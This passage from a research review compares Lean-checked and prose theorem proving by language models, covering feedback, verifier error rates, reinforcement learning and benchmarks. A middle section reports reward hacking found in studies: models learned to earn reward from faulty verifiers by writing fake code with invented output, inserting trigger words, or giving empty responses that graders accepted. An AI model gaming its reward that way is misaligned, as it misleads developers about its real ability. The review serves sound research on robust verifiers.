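Some of that gain comes from extra attempts. A run with two corrections can produce three proofs, so 32 runs can produce 96. Without corrections, the model scored about the same on MiniF2F, 90.5 percent, with 128 attempts. More correction made a clearer difference. With up to five corrections and a longer context, 32 runs solved 92.7 percent of the problems using at most 192 proofs. The model reached 92.2 percent with 8,192 attempts and no corrections.

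Lin and colleagues also let the model revise its proofs without seeing the error messages, and performance fell significantly. Since the number of revisions was the same, this is good evidence that the content of the messages helps, beyond the chance to try again.

In a similar experiment, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models, with no extra training in Lean, on 100 problems from PutnamBench in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*. Without feedback, every model solved only about 5 percent of the problems in 20 attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, seeing its previous proof and Lean's errors brought the largest improvement. Keeping notes on earlier attempts helped less, and a search tool for Lean's library helped least. Requena and colleagues plotted success against the number of proofs written, so extra attempts can't explain the gains. The full system, with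 up to 50 rounds and a larger reasoning budget, solved 54.7 percent of the whole benchmark.

Both experiments compare one Lean prover with another, so they provide limited evidence about a tax or a boost. Requena and colleagues found that the largest sources of error were choosing the wrong library theorems and tactics, or misusing them. Many such mistakes, like a wrong theorem name, can't occur in prose. Feedback that fixes them offsets part of the disadvantage of writing in Lean, and the prover could still do worse than a prose system.

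### The checker, the model and the data

NanoProof, HyperTree Proof Search, Seed-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 can all check their proofs with Lean, but their scores differ widely. Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof from scratch on a small budget, and it solved 50.8 percent of MiniF2F with 16 attempts per problem. They cite 99.6 percent for Seed-Prover, which builds on a large language model. They say nobody knows how small models with careful search compare with systems like Seed-Prover at equal compute, because earlier systems of NanoProof's type were not open to outside researchers. They therefore don't take the gap as proof that the small models are obsolete.

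In Requena and colleagues' experiment, Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models with identical tools and feedback. Gemini models often tried to import parts of Lean's library that were out of date or didn't exist, which accounted for 56 percent of errors by Gemini 3 Flash and 33 percent by Gemini 3 Pro. Stronger models also gained more from feedback, so improvements in general-purpose models may increase the value of a checker.

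Other experiments found smaller benefits. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained two existing 7-billion-parameter provers to consult Lean while reasoning, which raised their MiniF2F scores by 3.2 and 2.0 points with 128 attempts. Some of that gain may have come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the corrected proofs that the models first learned from. In the same study, basing the reward on details of Lean's errors worked no better than a simple pass or fail.

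Most of the benefit may come earlier, from using Lean to select training data. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first trained their models on about 800,000 examples that had passed Lean's check. Reinforcement learning with Lean then added only modest gains, and they attribute the small size of those gains to the quality of the earlier data. For the last stage of training, they skipped the check on new proofs to save computation. When they later checked a random sample of 2,000 of these proofs, 87.8 percent were valid. Their 32-billion-parameter model still reached 93.0 percent on MiniF2F, so a prover can evidently tolerate some wrong proofs in its training data. But the proofs in the original set came from Goedel-Prover-V2, which had learned with Lean.

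Chen, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) acknowledge in *Seed-Prover 1.5* that formal proof has imposed a "heavy performance tax", but argue that Lean is worth using because a model can learn in it by trial and error at large scale. Their prover works one lemma at a time and saves each lemma that Lean accepts. During reinforcement learning, its success rate on training problems rose from about 50 to nearly 90 percent, while its average attempt shrank from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000. On its own, it solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems, more than the previous version solved with much more computation.

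The complete Seed-Prover 1.5 system solved 580 problems. A separate model first writes a proof in prose, another turns it into a Lean outline, and the Lean prover fills in the lemmas. If the prover gets stuck on a lemma, the process starts again on that lemma alone. Chen and colleagues used the prose model to reject false lemmas when training the outline model, because this took less compute than disproving them in Lean. The additional 221 problems therefore came from a combination of prose reasoning, better planning, more search and the checker, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

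### What a fair test would hold fixed

Jiang and colleagues warn that scores from different provers aren't interchangeable, because the formal language, problem translations, library and computing budget vary. A fair test would start with identical copies of one pretrained model and give them the same new problems, in prose and in faithful Lean translations. The copies would need equal total budgets, as the definition of the tax requires, and the same search method and any help from other models would have to match.

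The copies would differ only in the language they write in and the feedback they receive. Three comparisons would then separate the effects:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Prose with a model as grader, against Lean with the same grader | The cost of writing in Lean |
| Lean with a model as grader, against Lean with the kernel's pass or fail | The value of an exact verdict |
| Lean with pass or fail only, against Lean with error messages too | The value of the error messages |

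The three differences add up to the overall tax or boost. For example, if writing in Lean lowers a model's score by 20 points, an exact verdict raises it by 8 and error messages raise it by 7, the overall tax is 5 points. The experiments by Lin and Requena mainly concern the feedback that a Lean prover receives, so they could show a large gain even if there is a tax overall. To measure the total, independent mathematicians would have to grade the final prose proofs, since the model may have learned to exploit the blind spots of the grader used in training.

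## Whether an exact checker makes reinforcement learning more effective

Without a fair test, the best evidence on how much an exact verdict helps comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately made a verifier give wrong verdicts and observed what the model learned. Training can tolerate a surprising number of wrong verdicts, as long as the model can't learn to cause them. The results favour proof checkers mainly because a model is less likely to learn to fool them, and less because they make so few mistakes.

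### How errors weaken the reward

A verifier can accept a wrong attempt, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. Let a be the share of wrong attempts that it accepts and b the share of right attempts that it rejects. If an accepted attempt earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, wrong attempts earn a on average and right attempts earn 1 − b. The difference is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

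Statisticians call this Youden's index, J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong attempts equally often. If J is negative, wrong attempts earn more reward on average than right ones.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. Attempts above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. Adding the same amount to every reward would change nothing, so only the gap in reward between right and wrong attempts matters. Random checker errors shrink that gap to a fraction J of its full size.

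For real error rates, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker, which compares the final answer with an answer key, accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4 percent of the right ones. A language model acting as grader accepted 33.6 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of the right ones. So

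rule checker: J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896

model grader: J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502.

The model grader provides about 56 percent as much signal as the rule checker. GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap that reaches the model is therefore J/σ. If half the attempts are right, J/σ is 2 for a perfect verifier, 1.80 for the rule checker and 1.02 for the model grader. The model grader's signal is then about 57 percent of the rule checker's, so dividing by σ hardly changes the comparison.

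Rad and colleagues then work out how p, the probability of a wrong attempt, should change during training:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p keeps falling towards zero, and a noisier verifier only makes it fall more slowly. If J is zero, the model gets no direction, and if J is negative, wrong attempts take over. No verifier helps when p = 1, because a model that never produces a right attempt gives training nothing to reinforce.

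Gupta and Joshi report that a 3-billion-parameter model, trained on Python programming tasks with artificial errors in the rewards, switched from learning to unlearning at J = 0, as predicted. But training has to stop at some point, so slower learning still lowers the final score. The model scored 20.8 with a perfect verifier. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

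The rule checker has no false positives only if every right answer counts as a success. *Cliff* (2026) compares an answer checker with a teacher model that also judges the reasoning. The two agreed on 85 to 90 percent of responses, and the answer checker accepted some responses whose reasoning the teacher rejected. The teacher makes mistakes too, so it is uncertain how many right answers came from bad arguments. If the goal is valid reasoning, each of those answers is a false positive. A kernel would catch these errors if the model wrote its arguments in Lean.

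### When Lean rejects sound mathematics

That proviso can greatly reduce the training signal. In an example with invented numbers, a model can prove 40 percent of its training problems correctly in prose, but only 2 percent of its Lean attempts compile. The checker accepts no wrong proofs, so a = 0, but it misses 38 of every 40 correct arguments, so b = 0.95 and J = 0.05. By this measure, the exact checker gives a tenth of the signal that the error-prone model grader gave on MATH-500.

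The trouble is worse in small groups. In a group of eight Lean attempts, the chance that all eight fail is 0.98⁸, or 85 percent. Every attempt then gets the same reward, so none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a perfect judge of prose, all eight attempts would fail only 1.7 percent of the time (0.6⁸). Making 64 attempts per problem would cut the share of Lean groups with no success to 27 percent, but would take eight times as much compute.

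Dividing by σ helps a little because it gives a rare success more weight. At a 2 percent success rate, σ is 0.14 and J/σ is 0.36. A perfect judge of the same mathematics would give 2.04, so Lean provides about a sixth of the full signal, compared with a twentieth without the division. This holds on average over large groups, but dividing by σ doesn't help a group with no successes.

Whether these rejections are errors depends on the developer's goal. If the goal is a model that writes Lean proofs, the rejections are correct, and the model fails 98 percent of the time. The rejections are false negatives only if the goal is better mathematics and Lean is a means of grading it.

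The rejections also aren't random, since the model can learn to avoid them by writing better Lean. In a similar experiment, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that rejected every answer written in English, even when it was correct. At the start, the verifier rejected almost every right answer. But a Qwen model soon switched to Chinese, and its accuracy then improved much as usual, though with a delay. An OLMo model instead repeated English words until the language-detection program no longer recognized its answers as English.

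A reward that comes only from Lean may therefore cause a delay but no lasting loss. The comparison favors this conclusion, because the Qwen model already knew Chinese, and writing a Lean proof takes more than switching languages. Egashira and colleagues also point out that if a verifier rejects everything in one domain, the model can't learn from its attempts there, however long training lasts. For Lean, such domains would include fields whose basic definitions are missing from Mathlib.

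The usual remedy is to teach the model some Lean before reinforcement learning begins. Suppose imitating existing proofs lets the model from the example write working Lean for half of its correct arguments. Its success rate then rises to 20 percent, J rises to 0.5, and only 17 percent of groups contain no success. This helps explain why Goedel-Prover-V2's training began with imitation and why AlphaProof's easier variations of a problem were useful. Both methods produce the first few successes that reinforcement learning needs.

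### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested how well training tolerates random errors in the rewards. On some of the training questions, they rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones. Gupta and Joshi report that with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of the questions (a J of only 0.2), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.82 to 72.02 percent on MATH-500, compared with 75.85 percent when all the rewards were correct.

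In the same study, however, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent of the questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the rewards of just 10 percent of individual attempts, instead of whole groups, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. MATH-500 scores may also overstate the ability of Qwen models. Entirely random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but one possible reason is that the model had already seen many of the test problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

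Errors that follow a pattern can do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues chose sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because a program can check them exactly, so they could measure the verifier's errors throughout training. They gave the verifier one fault at a time. The table shows how often the trained models got a new sum right in a single attempt.

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
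|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
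| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two random faults have the same J, 0.5, and did fairly little harm apart from OLMo's 80.0 percent result. The last fault left both models worse than before training. They learned to earn the reward by writing what looked like Python code followed by invented output. In the "Certainly" case, the models put that word in front of mostly sound arithmetic. Once nearly every answer earned the reward, it gave them no further incentive to improve.

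Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with what they call a trigger's conditional advantage. Let S be the set of attempts that contain the trigger t, and let A*(y) be the advantage of attempt y over its group as a perfect verifier would score it. Then

C(t) = (1/|S|) Σ A*(y), summed over the attempts y in S.

If C(t) is positive, attempts with the trigger tend to be better than average, and rewarding the trigger usually leads to a plateau. If C(t) is negative, the result depends on how common the trigger is. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8 percent of the untrained model's attempts, with C = −0.13. Rewarding it made the model repeat its instructions over and over, and accuracy fell to 2 percent. The phrase "let me verify" had a similar C of −0.14 but appeared in only 5.9 percent of attempts. It disappeared during training, and the model reached 89 percent accuracy.

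J cannot predict any of this, because it describes the verifier before the model has adapted to it. In one comparison, a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm.

Model graders have triggers that nobody planted. Zhao and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, tested graders with responses consisting of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. The average false-positive rate on these responses was 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B and 66.8 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. When they trained a model against a susceptible grader, 94 percent of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In an experiment by Li and colleagues, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty responses, which the grader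 accepted.

These graders are old, and the same tricks worked much less often on GPT-4o (14.6 percent) and o1 (6.0 percent). But even a low false-positive rate is risky if the model can find the trigger, because training will then make the trigger more common in the model's output.

### Exactness and resistance to exploitation

An opening phrase cannot affect whether a kernel accepts a proof, because a proof term contains no prose. Suppose a prose grader judges every proof correctly, except that it accepts any wrong proof containing a certain phrase, and that 1 percent of wrong proofs contain it. The grader starts with J = 0.99, better than the rule checker on MATH-500. If the model learns to put the phrase in every proof, the grader accepts everything and J falls to 0.

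Greater accuracy alone helps much less. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier called xVerify, which is far more accurate than the widely used Math-Verify but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Another system, TinyV, rechecks rejected answers, and recovering the correct ones added 2.6 to 2.8 points. Replacing a noisy but hard-to-exploit verifier with an exact one would probably bring gains of about this size, but if the model can exploit the existing verifier, it may learn nothing until that verifier is replaced.

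This supports the case for a boost better than exactness alone does, and it explains how training has worked without a kernel for models that write proofs in prose. A trained grader like DeepSeekMath-V2's can be good enough to learn from if its errors are ordinary and scattered. It still has to be accurate enough, and Yan and colleagues put the threshold somewhere between 81 and 92 percent. Graders with accuracy of 81 percent or lower made a model worse than it had been, while those with 92 percent or higher improved it.

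Some systematic errors are also harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), models learned programming from test suites that passed some wrong programs. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but the share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow, and accuracy on new problems did not suffer. The tests still separated right programs from wrong ones on average, and the models did not learn to exploit the tests' gaps.

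Developers can also repair a grader. Li and colleagues trained theirs to reject the triggers they had found, which prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives. But a new search found other triggers that still worked between 8.75 and 31 percent of the time. A kernel doesn't need this maintenance, although a model can still earn an undeserved reward from Lean if the formal statement is wrong.

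A developer may not need an exact verifier at every training step. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifier with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier at one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. The models kept producing the trigger, but alongside correct work, because the perfect verifier rewarded only correct work. A system that mostly learns from graded prose might get similar protection from occasional Lean problems. This would be harder to arrange than in arithmetic, where either verifier can check the same answer without translation.

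### Rewards for individual tactics

So far the reward has been a single pass or fail for the whole attempt. If a proof fails at its ninth tactic, training discourages the first eight as much as the ninth. But Lean also reports which tactics produced errors. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turned those reports into rewards for individual steps.

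Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and everything after it score −0.1. Later tactics get the lower score even if Lean reported no error in them, because they continue a proof that had already gone wrong. Kim and Yun then subtract the group's success rate from each score and add the result to the usual reward for the whole proof. They apply it only to the first token of each tactic, which is usually the tactic's name and so largely determines what it does.

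Suppose a quarter of the attempts in a group succeed, and one failed proof has five tactics, with an error in the third. The first two tactics receive −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30 and the other three receive −0.35, while each tactic in a successful proof receives 0.75. Training still discourages the sound steps of a failed proof, though slightly less than the other steps.

The scheme also lets the model learn when every attempt in a group fails. The attempts then all get the same reward for the whole proof, but their tactics still score −0.05 or −0.1. In the invented example, this would apply to 85 percent of the groups. The signal is weak, however, because the model learns only which steps to avoid more strongly than others.

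Kim and Yun tested the method on two provers with 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 training samples. STP-Lean improved most clearly on MiniF2F, the set of school-competition problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 56.7 percent. Training on pass or fail alone raised this by 1.2 points, and adding tactic rewards raised it by 2.5. On ProofNet, a harder set of undergraduate problems, neither kind of training helped with 64 attempts. For the other prover, a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, tactic rewards added 0.4 points on MiniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet more than training on pass or fail alone. Several of these differences are about as large as the variation between repeated tests.

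Rewarding only the tactics gave STP-Lean a lower MiniF2F score, 56.8 percent, because a model can write many valid steps without completing a proof. As with Leanabell-Prover-V2, most of the training benefit seems to come from the final pass-or-fail result for the whole proof.

The experiment also shows how false negatives can arise even with an exact kernel. Kim and Yun limited the time for checking each proof during training and counted anything slower as a failure. With a five-second limit, even fairly simple proofs often failed, and the model learned least. A fifteen-second limit gave the best results overall, sometimes better than a thirty-second one. Kim and Yun suggest that a moderate limit teaches the model to prefer short proofs, which are less likely to contain errors.

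### Does the training carry over to prose?

All of these gains are in writing Lean. For a developer that wants general reasoning, as OpenAI did in 2025, it also matters whether training against a formal checker improves reasoning outside the formal language. Two systems from 2026, Proof-R1 and VeriLogic, provide some evidence, but both use logic puzzles and small models.

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proof-R1. Each puzzle gives a list of premises, and the model must find which conclusion follows. The model first analyses the puzzle freely, then writes its argument as a series of steps, each with a conclusion, the earlier statements it depends on and the logical rule it uses. The checker is an SMT solver rather than a proof assistant. An SMT solver determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. For example, if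 the premises are that every engineer has access to a building and that Alex is an engineer, the solver checks the step "Alex has access" by adding "Alex does not have access" to the premises. The three statements can't all be true, so the step is valid and later steps may build on it.

A badly formed step earns 0, and a well-formed step that doesn't follow earns 0.1. A step that follows but breaks its stated rule or makes no progress earns 0.3, and a step that passes every check earns 1. When the final answer is right, only the steps it depends on share the credit.

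Zhang and colleagues compared Proof-R1 with the untrained model, imitation of worked examples, reinforcement learning on answers alone, an earlier method that rewards formally checked steps, and two systems that add logical checks without training. On the hard puzzles in ProverQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.9 percent with Proof-R1 and 40.0 percent with the best alternative. Removing the solver's check of each step lowered the Proof-R1 score by seven points, to 37.9 percent. The stronger Qwen3-8B scored 92.6 percent with the check and 90.3 percent without it. The two systems that need no training did slightly better with Qwen3-8B, but they used many more model calls for each puzzle.

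After training on ProverQA, the model also improved on two other collections of puzzles. Its accuracy rose from 80.9 to 94.9 percent on ProofWriter and from 88.9 to 90.9 percent on FOLIO. Zhang and colleagues did not report results on these two collections for training on answers alone, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with puzzles rather than from the solver. The puzzles also state their premises in formal logic as well as in English, so the model never has to translate an ambiguous sentence, a step where much ordinary reasoning goes wrong.

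*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean on questions whose answer can be true, false or unknown. The model argues for each answer in turn and writes Lean proofs for "true" and "false". Each argument gets its own reward, based on whether it reaches the right verdict, whether Lean accepts its proof, and whether it agrees with the final answer. At test time, the model can also revise a failed proof up to three times using Lean's messages.

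Across six collections of puzzles, the full system raised Qwen3-8B from 90.0 to 96.5 percent, Qwen3-4B from 76.7 to 90.4 percent and Llama-3.1-8B from 56.5 to 67.4 percent. Reinforcement learning on the answer and its format reached 92.7, 81.0 and 61.1 percent. These are substantial gains, but when Chen and colleagues took the system apart, training against Lean accounted for little of the improvement in Qwen3-8B:

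| Version of the system | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question in ordinary language, no training | 80.70% |
| Question translated into Lean, no training | 90.00% |
| Translation, training with random rewards | 91.94% |
| Translation, training on answers and format | 92.70% |
| Translation, training with separate rewards for each argument | 93.67% |
| Translation, Lean feedback at test time only | 92.64% |
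| Full system | 96.53% |

The largest gain, 9.3 points, came from having an AI system translate the question into Lean before any training. That system may have done some of the hard work of understanding the question. Training with random rewards did nearly as well as training with real ones. Separate rewards for each argument, which include the result of Lean's proof check, added 0.97 points over rewards for the answer and format, or about 16 of the 1,700 test questions. Lean's feedback at test time added more, 2.6 points without training and 2.9 points after it.

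The models in this comparison receive Lean translations and write Lean proofs even in the test, so VeriLogic does not test reasoning in prose. It is better evidence that a formal statement of the problem helps a small model and that a checker helps it correct itself. Proof-R1 is stronger evidence for transfer, because removing the formal check from its training lowered the number of correct answers. Its model still writes its argument in a rigid structure that the solver can read, however.

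In mathematics, LeanPRM showed that Lean's verdicts can train a model to judge prose proofs, which is a different skill from writing them. JURY-RL is more relevant to whether an exact checker makes reinforcement learning more effective. It trained models on problems without an answer key. The model attempts a problem several times, and its most common answer becomes a candidate that a Lean proof has to confirm.

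Without an outside check, training a model on its most common answer can sharply reduce accuracy. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to make its answers match one another. With the Lean check, three models did about as well as they did with a true answer key. One of them averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 with the key. The check was not exact because the system first had to translate each answer into a formal statement. Only 84.5 percent of the answers it accepted were right. In this experiment, Lean replaced the answer key without improving on it, so the method is most useful for problems that don't have one.

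## How far formal proofs lag behind prose proofs

The most direct way to measure the gap between formal and prose proofs is to give a model the same problems in prose and in Lean. Three teams did this with university-level problems in 2025 and 2026, and on all three benchmarks the models did far better in prose, often by 60 points or more. The best models have since closed much of that gap, at least on problems of this kind. By October 2026, three general models that could search Mathlib and test their code in Lean had proved every theorem in a graduate-level benchmark.

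### The same problems in both forms

*FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models on abstract and commutative algebra. FATE-H has 100 problems at the level of honours exams or graduate courses, and FATE-X has 100 at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond. Lean specialists wrote the formal statements. For 38 of the FATE-X problems, they first had to define concepts that Mathlib lacked. Each model had 64 attempts at each problem, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and no feedback from Lean.

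The best Lean score on FATE-H was 3 percent, reached by both OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and no model proved any FATE-X problem in Lean. Nearly all the models worked out a prose proof before writing any Lean, and mathematicians graded one prose proof per problem for four of them. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, got 71 percent right on FATE-H and 33 percent on FATE-X, but produced no valid Lean proofs on either. PhD students and postdocs in algebra, who had two and a half hours for five problems, scored 73 percent on FATE-H and 21 percent on FATE-X.

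If DeepSeek-R1's 71 percent accuracy held across all 64 attempts at each of the 100 FATE-H problems, it wrote about 4,500 correct prose arguments and failed to turn any of them into Lean proofs.

*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in mathematical analysis, the study of limits, continuity and integration. The benchmark has 100 undergraduate theorems (Level I) and 100 from PhD qualifying exams (Level II). Open-weight models had 32 attempts at each theorem in Lean, again without tools. Three of these models also wrote one prose proof per theorem, which GPT-5.5 graded. GLM-5.1 wrote 90 fully correct prose proofs on Level I and 75 on Level II, but in Lean it proved one theorem on Level I and none on Level II.

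The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one attempt in prose and with 64 (FATE) or 32 (MA-ProofBench) attempts in Lean. FATE-H and Level I are the easier sets.

| Model | Easier set, prose | Easier set, Lean | Harder set, prose | Harder set, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (FATE) | 71 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (FATE) | 48 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (FATE) | 39 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
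| Kimina-Prover (FATE) | 35 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (MA-ProofBench) | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (MA-ProofBench) | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B (MA-ProofBench) | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

The strongest commercial models did somewhat better in Lean. GPT-5.5 proved 16 percent of Level I and 5 percent of Level II within eight attempts.

The third benchmark, *QuantumLean-Bench*, has 932 problems from quantum physics, computing, chemistry and related fields, each in a prose and a Lean version. GPT-5.4 got 96.1 percent right in prose and 36.1 percent in Lean by the benchmark's strict measure. Answers are graded from 0 to 2, and GPT-5.4's average in Lean was 62.1 percent of full marks. If the strict measure counts only answers with full marks, 52 percent of the Lean answers earned one mark (0.361 + 0.52/2 = 0.621). A kernel gives no partial credit, so the strict score is fairer to compare with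 the other two benchmarks.

### Lenient graders, ready-made statements and unequal attempts

A lenient grader would make the gap look too wide. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, missed 62 percent of the flawed proofs it judged in AdvancedMathBench. Suppose GPT-5.5 was just as lenient with GLM-5.1 and also accepted every correct proof. The true share of correct proofs on Level I, x, would then satisfy

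x + 0.62(1 − x) = 0.90,

which gives x = 0.74. The same calculation for Level II gives 0.34. GLM-5.1 would still have solved 74 and 34 problems in prose, compared with one and none in Lean. Leniency on that scale would exaggerate the gap, especially on the harder problems, but could not have created it. On FATE, mathematicians did the grading and the gap was just as plain. Human grading has its own uncertainty, though. In a test on ten research problems, the best model got "six or seven" right, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

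Other features of these benchmarks favoured Lean. The models had many attempts in Lean and only one in prose. They also received a formal statement that experts had written and checked. On MA-ProofBench, three reviewers translated each statement back into ordinary mathematics, and at least two had to approve it. Someone with a new theorem has to write and check the formal statement before starting the proof, so these scores leave out part of the work a formal proof requires.

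A formal statement can also include the answer. If the original problem is to find the largest number with some property, the formal version may only require a proof that the largest is 7. When George Tsoukalas introduced PutnamBench in 2024, he explained that its Lean versions keep the answer separate from the theorem, so a tester can either supply the answer or make the prover find it.

The prose scores on FATE may be too low because the models' task was to produce Lean. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 reasoned better when they asked it only for a prose proof. Requiring Lean may therefore make a model's reasoning worse, even before it translates its proof.

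In FATE and MA-ProofBench, however, the models had to write whole Lean proofs without running them. Few people would use a proof assistant that way, since its error messages are much of its value. Requena and colleagues found that general models solve far more problems when they can read those messages. The matched comparisons show how poorly the models wrote Lean without them. Requiring a Lean proof at the end would let the model run Lean along the way, and would reduce its performance much less.

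### Why correct arguments failed in Lean

Lean experts examined the FATE-H attempts in which the prose proof was correct but the Lean proof was not. Of DeepSeek-R1's 71 such attempts, 70 cited Mathlib theorems or definitions that don't exist or used real ones incorrectly, 70 showed a weak grasp of Lean's syntax, types or usual ways of structuring a proof, and 63 altered the opening lines of the file. Of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 39, 35 had similar problems with Mathlib and 36 had similar problems with Lean itself.

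Only three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's Lean proofs departed from the prose argument, and none of DeepSeek-R1's did. The models usually followed the right plan in Lean but got the details wrong. This is encouraging for the approach of solving problems in prose and translating the solutions into Lean afterwards, because a search tool can correct a wrong theorem name without changing the argument.

Invented names were also common on MA-ProofBench, but Pu and colleagues separate two causes. Sometimes the theorem exists and the model has left out its namespace, the prefix Lean needs to find it. In other cases the model has guessed a plausible name for a theorem that isn't in the library. A missing namespace can be fixed in one line, but replacing a nonexistent theorem may require proving a whole lemma.

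In analysis, Mathlib often measures the size of a set with a number type that includes infinity but no negative numbers, and models confused this type with the ordinary real numbers. A reader of a prose proof would hardly notice the difference, but Lean rejects the proof.

The other main failure was an incomplete proof. Some models wrote `sorry` in place of a hard step. Others relied on an automatic tactic that couldn't prove the step. For example, they used `linarith`, which handles linear inequalities, on a nonlinear one. In the sample of failures that Pu and colleagues inspected, Gemini 3.1 Pro left 80 Level II proofs incomplete, far more than the other models. These failures are harder to interpret than a wrong name, because the model may have had an argument it couldn't express in Lean, or it may have had no argument at all. On the hardest problems, some of what looks like failure to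 translate a proof into Lean may therefore be failure to find the proof.

Skill at writing prose proofs was a poor predictor of skill at writing Lean proofs. GLM-5.1 wrote more correct prose proofs than DeepSeek-V3.2 on both levels of MA-ProofBench, but DeepSeek-V3.2 proved seven Level I theorems in Lean, while GLM-5.1 proved one. Nemotron-3-Nano, which uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, proved four. It had trained on a large collection of Lean proofs, which probably explains how it beat much larger models. On FATE-H, DeepSeek-R1 beat all three specialized provers in prose but lost to all of them in Lean.

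The FATE results also offer evidence on whether training in Lean improves reasoning in prose. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 both descend from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. Despite extensive practice in Lean, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 only did about as well as V3 at the prose stage, while DeepSeek-R1 did much better than either. Jiang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's advantage to "effective reflection", the ability to find a flaw in an argument and repair it. When DeepSeek-Prover-V2 got stuck, it tended to start again or rephrase the argument with the same logic, and it sometimes blamed the problem statement. But the training of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that rewards from Lean caused the gap between them.

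### How quickly the scores went out of date

*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying et al., March 2026) reports results for models that could use Lean while they worked. The benchmark has 200 advanced undergraduate and graduate problems. Models had 40 turns per problem to search Mathlib, run code and read error messages before submitting a proof. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 33.5 percent, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 18.5 percent. Models that frequently ran code tended to do better, while a common failure was to keep searching for a lemma that didn't exist.

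A later version of the benchmark has the same two tools and 40-turn limit. On October 29, 2026, Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) had four entries tied at 100 percent on its private set of 100 problems. Three were general models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1), and the fourth was AlephProver, a specialized system. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each missed one problem.

Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable, so the rise from 33.5 to 100 percent isn't an exact measure of progress. But the newer version also has scores for older models. The February 2026 preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26 percent and Gemini 4 Argon scored 99 percent, both at an average cost of 78 cents a problem. The tools did not change, so nearly all of that improvement must have come from the model.

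A low score on this leaderboard doesn't always mean a model is weak at mathematics. Vals AI found that DeepSeek V4 proved nearly everything it submitted but scored only 16 percent, because it usually ran out of its 40 turns before submitting anything.

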